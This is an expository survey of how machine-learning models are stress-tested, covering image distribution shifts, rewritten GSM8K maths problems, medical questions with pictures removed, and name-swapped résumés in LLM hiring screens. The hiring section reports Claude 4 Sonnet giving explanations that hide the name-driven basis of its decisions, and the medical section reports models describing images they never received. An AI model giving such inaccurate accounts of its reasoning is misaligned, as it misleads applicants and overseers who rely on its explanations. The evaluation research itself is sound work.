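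Training on altered pictures did help on one such shift, ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A network trained with two methods of altering pictures scored 11.2 points above expectation on it. Another network, trained against optimised attacks, scored 22.7 points above expectation and 5.7 points above its ordinary counterpart.

Networks trained against attacks also had good effective robustness, averaging 6.7 points above expectation, on a video test that scores each network on its worst answer among nearly identical neighbouring frames. But among the ResNet-50s, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points.

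Accuracy on some individual kinds of damage, such as brightening or blurring, predicted accuracy on new datasets better than the average over all kinds did. But training a network on brightened or blurred pictures didn't make it substantially more robust on the new datasets. A synthetic test can therefore be useful for comparing existing models even if training to pass it helps little.

Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images as NoisyStudent scored 0.2 points below expectation. CLIP and its successors later made larger gains on ObjectNet.

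Most of the synthetic tests in this study also didn't test for spurious correlations. Blurring a photograph of a cow doesn't show whether a network relies on grass to recognize the cow, as pasting the cow onto a beach would. For backgrounds, the closest evidence is Madras and Zemel's finding that group DRO helps much less on real out-of-context photographs than on composite images of birds. This also suggests that progress on synthetic images carries over only weakly to real ones, but the comparison covers just one composite dataset and one collection of photographs.

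### If ordinary accuracy already ranks the models

Developers may not need stress tests to choose a model. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that accuracy on new data usually followed ordinary accuracy very closely. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that a straight line explains on the probit scale.

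| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A re-collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region only | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New sites (networks pretrained on ImageNet) | 0.881 | 66 |
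| Camera-trap photographs | New sites (networks trained from scratch) | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, the models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. Even accuracy in the worst region of the satellite images followed the pattern. Where this holds, a developer can choose the model with the highest held-out score, and a stress test that ranks the models differently is misleading.

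This is a strong argument for many everyday shifts, but it applies only to ranking. To predict a model's accuracy, a developer needs the line's slope and height, which requires testing several models on labelled examples from the new source. The line also provides little information about models with nearly equal scores, such as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 retrained ResNet-50s.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on the new data had no reliable linear relationship. One dataset contains images of tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect whether a patch contains a tumour. Among models that got 95% right on the ordinary test, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained large when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds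 alone don't explain it. The hospitals mainly differed in how they stained and photographed the tissue. A developer could not have told from held-out scores alone that this shift was different.

### Benchmarks on which shortcuts still work

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line is common because researchers have been testing on the wrong shifts. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test for spurious correlations but its new data don't make those correlations harmful. A model that uses every correlation in its training data can still do well on such a benchmark.

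Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tubes to detect collapsed lungs would miss untreated patients. But if most of the collapsed lungs in a second hospital's X-rays have also been treated, the model will do well on those too, and testing it there won't expose the problem.

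A good test therefore needs new data in which relying on the cue no longer helps. The earlier paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) states that the correlation between the unwanted cue and the label must be reversed in the new data, or the cue's signal must be weak enough relative to the noise.

To see how this affects the line, suppose a real sign of disease gives the right answer for 80% of patients everywhere, while a cue gives the right answer for 90% of patients in the training data. Some models follow the real sign, some follow the cue, and some follow each for half the patients.

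| Share of patients for whom the model follows the cue | Held-out accuracy | New data, cue right for 85% | New data, cue right for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 82.5% | 70% |
| All | 90% | 85% | 60% |

If the cue is right for 85% of the new patients, models with higher held-out accuracy also do better on the new data, even though their advantage comes entirely from the cue. If the cue is right for only 60%, those models do worse than the others, because the cue is still better than guessing but less reliable than the real sign.

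Salaudeen and colleagues derive general conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examine still show accuracy on the line. They recommend that designers of future benchmarks look for events that change the correlations in real data, such as a pandemic.

Their criticism doesn't refute Miller and colleagues' findings. If a developer wants a classifier for next year's satellite images, next year's images are the right test, even if every shortcut still works on them. Researchers go wrong when they use such a test to claim that a model doesn't depend on shortcuts.

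A benchmark that lacks the line doesn't necessarily test for shortcuts, either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between ordinary and new accuracy negative. Anyone who picks benchmarks because they lack the line may therefore include some that merely have unreliable labels.

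### Chest X-rays where better models do worse

In the made-up example, the models differ only in how much they use the cue. Real models also differ in general ability, which can produce a rising line overall even if the cue harms many people. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases with a method called OODSelect:

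1. Train many different models on the same data. Record each one's held-out accuracy and which of the new examples it gets right.
2. Choose how many new examples to select. Give every example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjust the weights to make the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the chosen number.
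3. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the selection.

They applied this to 1,800 models that decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The training X-rays came from four collections, and the 71,433 new ones came from a fifth collection. The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on all the new X-rays was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 (77% of the new X-rays), the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher held-out accuracy tended to be less accurate on that subset.

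To score higher overall, such a model has to gain more than 3.3 points on the remaining 23% for each point it loses on the large subset (0.77 / 0.23).

The subsets were smaller in other datasets. Correlations were at least moderately negative (−0.3 or below) on about half of a set of online comments and a quarter of a set of camera-trap pictures, but on only 6% of a set of sketches.

Two comparisons suggest that the chest X-ray result isn't just an effect of taking a subset or choosing hard examples. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. X-rays without an abnormality were about as common in the subset (39%) as in the full set (38%), so the result is unlikely to come simply from some models calling more patients healthy. The pattern persisted, though less strongly, when the researchers selected examples with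 one family of networks and checked them with another.

But they used the same X-rays to find the subset and to check it. The experiment shows that the pattern extends to new models, not that a hospital could tell in advance which new patients belong to the subset. Certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were more common in the subset (68%, compared with 61% overall), but the difference is too small to identify individual patients. A correlation also doesn't measure how many more patients the better models got wrong.

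Vision-language models not trained on these tasks didn't show the reversal. Across the five image datasets reported, their accuracy on the original data correlated with their accuracy on the selected examples at between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues don't take this as evidence that the models avoid shortcuts, because the models weren't trained specifically on the original data. Both sets might be new to the models, or both might have been in their training data, since many of these datasets are public.

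### Driving predictions and language-model agents

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about models that predict how vehicles will move. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, they tested four such models using about 45,000 recorded driving scenes. In one experiment, they held out the 15% of scenes with the most road users that people had judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour. They then removed those road users from the held-out scenes, which ideally shouldn't affect predictions for the car.

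A measure based on the distance between predicted and actual endpoints rose by 20 to 23% in all four models, compared with ordinary validation scenes. The models' ranking stayed the same on this measure and on three of the other four. On the last one, two closely matched models swapped places.

The models' ranking depended much more on the choice of measure than on the shift. A model called AutoBot had the lowest collision rate of the four but the largest average distance from the true path, both before and after the shift. A developer would therefore need to decide which kind of error matters before asking whether the ranking stays the same after the shift. The comparison covers only four models, each trained once per experiment.

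The evidence is thinner for language-model agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that rankings by average score don't carry over to new conditions. Their main measurements come from an earlier contest with 149 teams, in which agents handled industrial maintenance tasks. The organisers compared rankings on a public leaderboard with those in a hidden evaluation.

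| Contest track | Entries compared | Rank correlation, public and hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | −0.13 |

The planning scores support a moderate version of the argument. Public rank was a useful but far from perfect guide to hidden rank, and average scores fell by 11.3 points. Some of the reshuffling was probably unavoidable, because the 20 teams had only eight different public scores. For execution, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. This rules out the near-perfect agreement of the ImageNet rankings, but not a moderate positive relationship. Patel and colleagues call the execution result only suggestive.

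They also cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between rankings on six agent benchmarks. These benchmarks may require different skills, so we should expect some disagreement even if every ranking is accurate. They describe Recht and colleagues as showing that a modest shift greatly changes rankings, but the ImageNet rankings in that study hardly changed.

Patel and colleagues' remedy is still only a proposal. They would give each agent *c* a score for predictive validity:

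PV(c) = α × average score − β × variation in rank across new conditions − γ × spread of scores across tasks

The new conditions would include held-out tasks, unfamiliar types of equipment and reworded requests. The researchers haven't yet chosen the weights α, β and γ or tested whether this score predicts later performance better than a plain average. They have specified which results they would count as refuting their position. For example, they would accept that ordinary rankings carry over well enough unless rankings in the original and new conditions correlate below 0.85 for at least two of the three kinds of change.

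## Rewritten maths and medical questions for language models

A model's score on a held-out test is evidence of how it handles new inputs only if the model hasn't already seen the test. A model that has memorised a question and its answer can get it right without being able to solve it. Researchers who train an image classifier on a fixed collection can keep the test pictures out of the training data. Developers of language models often can't be sure they have kept a test out, because they train on huge amounts of web text that may include popular tests and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination.

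*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) describes the same problem in models that forecast quantities such as electricity demand. It recommends altering the inputs at test time, so that even a model trained on the original data can't have been trained on the altered version.

Researchers test language models in a similar way, by rewriting well-known questions. If a model does worse on the rewritten questions, it may have memorised the originals, or the rewriting may have made the questions harder.

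### One phone call, six versions

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school maths problems with worked solutions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates. They marked the names and numbers that could vary, chose a range for each number, and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each template, which gave 50 complete sets of 100 problems. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models solved.

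GSM-Symbolic also adds or removes clauses to change a question's difficulty. Its NoOp variant adds a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A call costs $0.60 a minute, dropping to $0.50 after 10 minutes. How much does a 60-minute call cost? | $31 |
| New numbers | A call costs $0.80 a minute, dropping to $0.60 after 15 minutes. How much does a 45-minute call cost? | $30 |
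| One clause fewer | The price stays at $0.60. | $36 |
| One clause more | The price drops again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes. | $24 |
| Two clauses more | There is also a 25% discount on bills over $10. | $18 |
| Irrelevant clause | As the original, but calls were 10% cheaper last year. | $31 |

The new numbers and the irrelevant clause in this table are illustrations, and the other versions come from Mirzadeh and colleagues. In one of their own NoOp problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of that day's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

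### The scores in 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, showing each one eight solved problems first. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
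| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers lowered most models' scores by a few points but barely affected GPT-4o's. Changing only the names had less effect than changing only the numbers. Extra clauses greatly lowered the small models' scores. They didn't lower the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), but the irrelevant clause lowered it by 15 points.

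Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They also mention contamination as a possible reason for better scores on the original problems. The drops on new numbers and on NoOp differ greatly in size, though, and critics have challenged the two results on different grounds.

### Chance and harder sums

A score on 100 problems is imprecise. A model that can solve 85% of such problems will usually score between 78% and 92% on a random 100. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) allowed for this and found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, while one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. When they tested seven models from the various families together, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

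Two of those four significant results may come from a copying error. In the original paper, Llama3-8b and Llama3-8b-instruct, a version with further training, have the same average and spread on the new problems, although they scored 61% and 74% on the original ones. Gemma-7b and its instruct version also have the same score on the new problems.

If the original problems were typical, a model's score on them should be similar to its scores on the 50 new sets. Phi-3-mini's score on the originals was 1.5 standard deviations above its average on the new sets (one standard deviation was 2.9 points), which isn't remarkable. Gemma2-9b-it's score was 2.6 standard deviations above its average. Few models stand out individually, but 22 of the 25 did better on the originals than on the average new set, so the originals were probably somewhat easier for them.

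In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models. They accounted for the fact that each original problem and its 50 versions tend to be similarly hard because they share a template. Eight models declined significantly. Llama3-8b was one of them, which supports the suspicion of a copying error.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a student who understands a problem will solve it whatever names it uses, so a model that solves some versions and not others doesn't understand it. This is a reasonable argument about consistency, but it doesn't show that models do better on problems they have seen.

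Even a real decline may have nothing to do with memory, because the new numbers are often larger. In one original problem, 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls make 62 toys, so the answer is 14. In the template, the first three numbers range from 5 to 100 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original problem.

Ivanova and colleagues used a separate addition test to estimate how much this matters. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right an estimated 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across all the problems. For Llama3-8b-instruct, which adds more reliably, the difference was less than a point. These estimates cover only one of the 100 templates.

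Długosz and colleagues confirmed that larger numbers are more common throughout the new problems. They measured the size of the numbers in each problem by summing their base-10 logarithms, which roughly counts the digits. After they adjusted for number size, the decline was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. Larger numbers may not explain all of the decline in those four, since adjusting for a second factor can also make a real effect harder to detect.

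The models seem to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's decline disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the sums, as we would expect if arithmetic was the problem. Large numbers had little or no effect on Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, and both models' declines disappeared when the researchers reworded the solved examples. For these two models, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

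Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that arithmetic can't explain much of the decline. They checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points, but the score fell by eight. Harder sums therefore seem to explain a small part of the decline in some models and most of it in others.

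### Is the extra clause really irrelevant?

Neither objection explains the NoOp results. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on NoOp than on the original problems. First showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause helped only some of them.

Using the clause was not always clearly a mistake. o1-preview was plainly wrong on a problem that asks how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. It took off 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might reasonably do the same, since the donation has no other purpose in the question.

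*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new NoOp test of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, meant to be irrelevant, for 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. With these clauses, accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On those problems, the three models lost between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from no loss.

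With 117 problems, the margin of error is about four points for a model that gets 95% right. The experiment therefore rules out a drop anywhere near GPT-4o's original 32 points on clauses of this kind, but it can't rule out a small drop.

A language model chose the clauses, though, and it may have rejected the ones that mislead language models. One rejected clause said that bags of a product contained 8 kilograms each last season, which most people would ignore in a question about this season. This is less of a worry because a second model accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with the first model's 12%, and there was still no measurable drop. A better check would be to give the same problems to people and count how often they use the clause.

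### Later models

Researchers still quote the NoOp figures. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), which looks for the parts of a model responsible for such mistakes, opens by citing the drop of up to 65%. That figure comes from Phi-3-mini, a small 2024 model, and doesn't describe current models.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports how adding irrelevant text to the questions affected the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Across four levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's average accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.2 points, and GPT-5.5's by between −0.5 and +0.3. The largest drop was in GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Individual answers can change even when the average doesn't, for example if the added text turns 3% of the answers from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right.

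Changes of format still cause more trouble for some models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to problems from AIME, an American school competition much harder than GSM8K. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost far more, and some fell to 0% on certain changes. All the models did relatively well with changes of wording. The open-weight models had trouble with distorted syntax and text encoded as visual patterns, so their scores may reflect difficulty reading the problems more than difficulty with the maths.

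Reasoning models still sometimes use irrelevant numbers. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 uses the contents of an inserted sentence in its solution, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Medical questions without their pictures

Many medical test questions come with a picture, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. A tester can remove the picture and see whether the model still answers correctly. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. In another test, they replaced the pictures in 40 NEJM questions with ones that made a different option correct.

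The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the change. A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly even with the pictures.

| Model | JAMA, picture removed | NEJM, picture removed | 175 picture-dependent questions, picture removed | 40 questions, picture swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% | 83.3% → 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% | 80.8% → 47.5% |
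| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% | 76.7% → 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% | 71.7% → 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% | 36.7% → 41.7% |

Most of the models scored nearly as well on the JAMA questions without the pictures. Three clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues found that most of these questions could be answered from the text, even though they include pictures, so a high score without the pictures is not evidence of a shortcut.

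The 175 picture-dependent questions are better evidence. Without the pictures, four of the models scored between 34% and 38%, too far above the 20% expected from guessing to be luck on that many questions. GPT-5's score without the pictures was more than half its score with them. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which is arguably the right response. However, the instructions told the models to reply only with an option, so guessing was hardly a fault in the others.

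Gu and colleagues ran two further tests on the same 175 questions to show how the models guessed. In one, they shuffled the answer options. Without the pictures, GPT-5's score fell by ten questions, from 37.7% to 32.0%. With the pictures, it rose by eight questions. The researchers suggest that the rise may be random variation. The fall could be too, so this is weak evidence that models rely on the order of the options.

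The other test replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones taken from other questions. With the pictures, this made the questions easier, and GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9% when all four wrong options were irrelevant. Without the pictures, its score fell to exactly 20%. GPT-5 must therefore have been using information from the original wrong options. It may have recognised the whole question from its training data, since many of these questions are online. It may also have used patterns in how question writers choose wrong options, such as making them resemble the right one.

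These scores show how well the usual benchmark score measures the ability to read medical images. They do not estimate accuracy in ordinary use, because doctors seldom ask about an X-ray without supplying it.

### When a different picture makes a different answer right

Swapping the picture instead tests whether models change their answer when they should, as most contrast sets do. GPT-5 lost 32 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini lost slightly more. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned links between pictures and answers instead of interpreting the pictures.

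The scores also show that the models used the new pictures to some extent. A model that kept giving its old answers after the swap would be wrong on every question it had originally got right. GPT-5 got about half of the swapped questions right, well above the 20% expected from guessing.

The researchers acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder to interpret. They could have tested this by asking doctors to answer both versions. It would also help to know how many of the wrong answers matched the old answer. If nearly all did, that would suggest the models were relying on memory, whereas difficulty would be the more likely cause if the mistakes were spread over the other options.

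Gu and colleagues combine the five tests into a single robustness score, which is hard to interpret. The first test penalises a model if its accuracy drops when the pictures are removed, so a model that properly depends on the pictures scores worse. The second penalises a model if its accuracy stays above chance without the pictures, so a model that ignores them also scores worse.

They also read the models' explanations. Some models gave the right answer but supported it with features that weren't in the picture, and some described a picture they had never received. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini.

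### What the clinicians found in the benchmarks

The clinicians rated each benchmark from 1 to 3 on ten criteria. Five were about reasoning, such as how many steps a question takes and whether the answer would affect treatment, and the other five were about the pictures, such as how closely a person has to look. Agreement among the clinicians was fairly good, between 0.67 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

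| Benchmark | Reasoning needed | Dependence on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM | High | High |
| JAMA | High | Low, mostly answerable from the text |
| VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA, MIMIC-CXR | Low | High |
| OmniMedVQA | Low | Low |

GPT-5 scored 87.4% on OmniMedVQA, 86.6% on JAMA and 80.9% on NEJM. Only the NEJM questions require both careful reasoning and careful examination of the images. A hospital that wants help reading scans would learn little from the first two scores, even if no model had been trained on the questions.

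### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

Testers can also make a memorised answer useless by removing it from the options. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer for 68 of them. For example, if a patient only needs reassurance and reassurance is no longer listed, a model that reasons through the case should choose the new option.

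| Model | Original | Right answer replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Every drop was statistically significant, even with only 68 questions. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that really reasons should do equally well on both.

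But the new version also requires a model to rule out the remaining options, not just rank them. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to reassurance being the right answer, 25% to a blood test, and 15% to the other options combined. It answers the original question correctly by choosing reassurance. Once reassurance is removed, it has to determine whether the blood test is wrong or only worse than an option that isn't listed. This is hard when the question is about the best next step, because the second-best step may still be reasonable. Of the 100 changed questions, 32 failed the clinician's check, which suggests that this is a real problem.

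The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. This may be because the other models were matching patterns, or because the new format is harder and reasoning models are better at checking options one by one.

Three simple controls would help to separate these explanations. First, doctors could answer both versions, as with the swapped pictures. Second, testers could ask the question without any options. If a model then answers "reassurance" but picks the blood test from the list, it knows the medicine and has trouble with the format. Third, testers could replace a wrong answer with the odd option. Gu and colleagues did something similar when they replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". With the pictures present, all five models they tested scored 2 to 7 points higher, so the unusual option did no harm when the right answer was still in the list.

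*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) does include doctors for comparison. Its questions are designed to mislead anyone who applies a familiar solution without checking that it fits. Models including o1 and versions of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek did poorly compared with the doctors, so the questions weren't too hard for everyone. However, the researchers designed the questions around weaknesses they expected language models to have, so the gap probably exaggerates the doctors' advantage on ordinary cases.

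Testers can also write new questions instead of altering old ones. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark that testers can regenerate whenever they need fresh questions. A model can't have memorised questions written after it was trained. But new questions have no familiar originals to compare them with, so a low score could mean only that they are difficult.

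## Job applications with changed names

Some employers now use language models to help decide which applicants to interview. A name has no bearing on how well someone would do a job, so a model should make the same decision about two applications that differ only in the name. In a paired test of this counterfactual invariance, the tester sends a model the same application twice, for example once with a name that suggests a Black applicant and once with a name that suggests a White one.

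### From newspaper advertisements to language models

The changed-name test comes from field experiments on human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly assigning them White-sounding or Black-sounding names. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. In a later experiment by Kline and colleagues with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact from employers by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

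An employer who received one résumé under two names would probably notice, so these experimenters compare averages over many employers. A language model can judge both versions of an application in separate requests, without seeing the first when it judges the second. If it accepts only the Black applicant's version in *b* of *n* pairs, and only the White applicant's version in *c* of them, the gap in interview rates is

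(b − c) / n.

With 222 pairs, *b* = 30 and *c* = 10, the gap is 9 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. The gap can be small even when many answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Some changes may also be unrelated to the name, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Testers can measure this by repeating some requests unchanged, as Keita and colleagues did on a small scale.

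### A simple prompt and a fuller one

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran paired tests on seven models, using about 110 real résumés of information technology workers. They varied the name on each résumé to suggest a Black or White man or woman, as in "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)", and changed the e-mail address to match. The prompt told the model to screen candidates and answer only yes or no. It also included one of four warnings against discrimination, and the results below are averages over the four.

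The simple prompt gave no details about the employer. The fuller prompt named the company and the job's location and included text about the company's culture from its public careers page. The table compares the simple prompt with one for jobs at Meta. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours Black or female applicants.

| Model | Interview rate, simple prompt | Race gap, simple prompt | Interview rate, Meta prompt | Race gap, Meta prompt | Sex gap, Meta prompt |
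|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.1 | 59% | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% | 1.1 | 68% | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.5 | 49% | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 1.9 | 40% | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | −0.7 | 54% | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0.5 | 83% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 0.5 | 80% | 2.1 | 0.3 |

With the simple prompt, a tester would have concluded that the models were close to fair. With the Meta prompt, every model favoured Black applicants, and most of them also clearly favoured women. The bias went in the same direction when Karvonen and Marks used General Motors or Palantir instead. They suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted that language.

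Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the race gap on the Meta prompt to between 0 and 4 points in the three commercial models tested this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test. The gap returned, at about 5 to 8 points, when the researchers added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Despite this instruction, GPT-4o accepted about 20% of applicants, Gemini 47% and Claude 62%.

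The models' written reasons never mentioned race or sex. For 63 résumés in one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on which version it was given, but none of its explanations mentioned this. It accepted Tamika Williams "despite some format issues" and rejected Todd Baker partly for an outdated résumé format, although the two résumés were laid out identically.

### Why the gap grew

Part of the increase arises because a name can change a decision only if the application is close to the borderline, and few applications are that close when a model accepts 95% of them. Suppose application scores follow a bell curve, the model accepts those above some threshold, and one group's names add a small fixed bonus. The same bonus then produces a gap in acceptance rates nearly four times as large when the model accepts half the applications as when it accepts 95%.

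That could account for much of the change in Gemma-2 27B, but not in the commercial models. By that explanation, the fall in GPT-4o's interview rate from 75% to 59% should have made the gap about 1.2 times as large, but it became about six times as large. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the expected factor is 1.5 and the observed one is about eight. These ratios are rough because the gaps on the simple prompt are so small, but the fuller prompt seems to have made these models respond more strongly to names.

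Both prompts used the same name change, which isolated the cue equally well in each. The result from the simple prompt was correct for that prompt but didn't carry over to the fuller one. A paired test therefore needs a realistic context as well as a clean edit, and the tester can't tell from the edit alone which missing detail will matter.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the fuller prompts still leave out detailed job descriptions, which would normally be central to screening. Their 6.6-point gap for GPT-4o therefore can't be taken as the gap at Meta or any other company. To measure its own gap, an employer would have to run the test with its own prompt and a sample of its own applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) comes closer to such a test, using 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants for 6,006 real job postings. The researchers invented the applicants but matched their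 education and work history to each posting's area and industry.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, report that the gap in that study reversed direction between older and newer models. They ran their own name tests on five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the rate for Black applicants was 0.2 points below that for White applicants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 below to 0.2 above.

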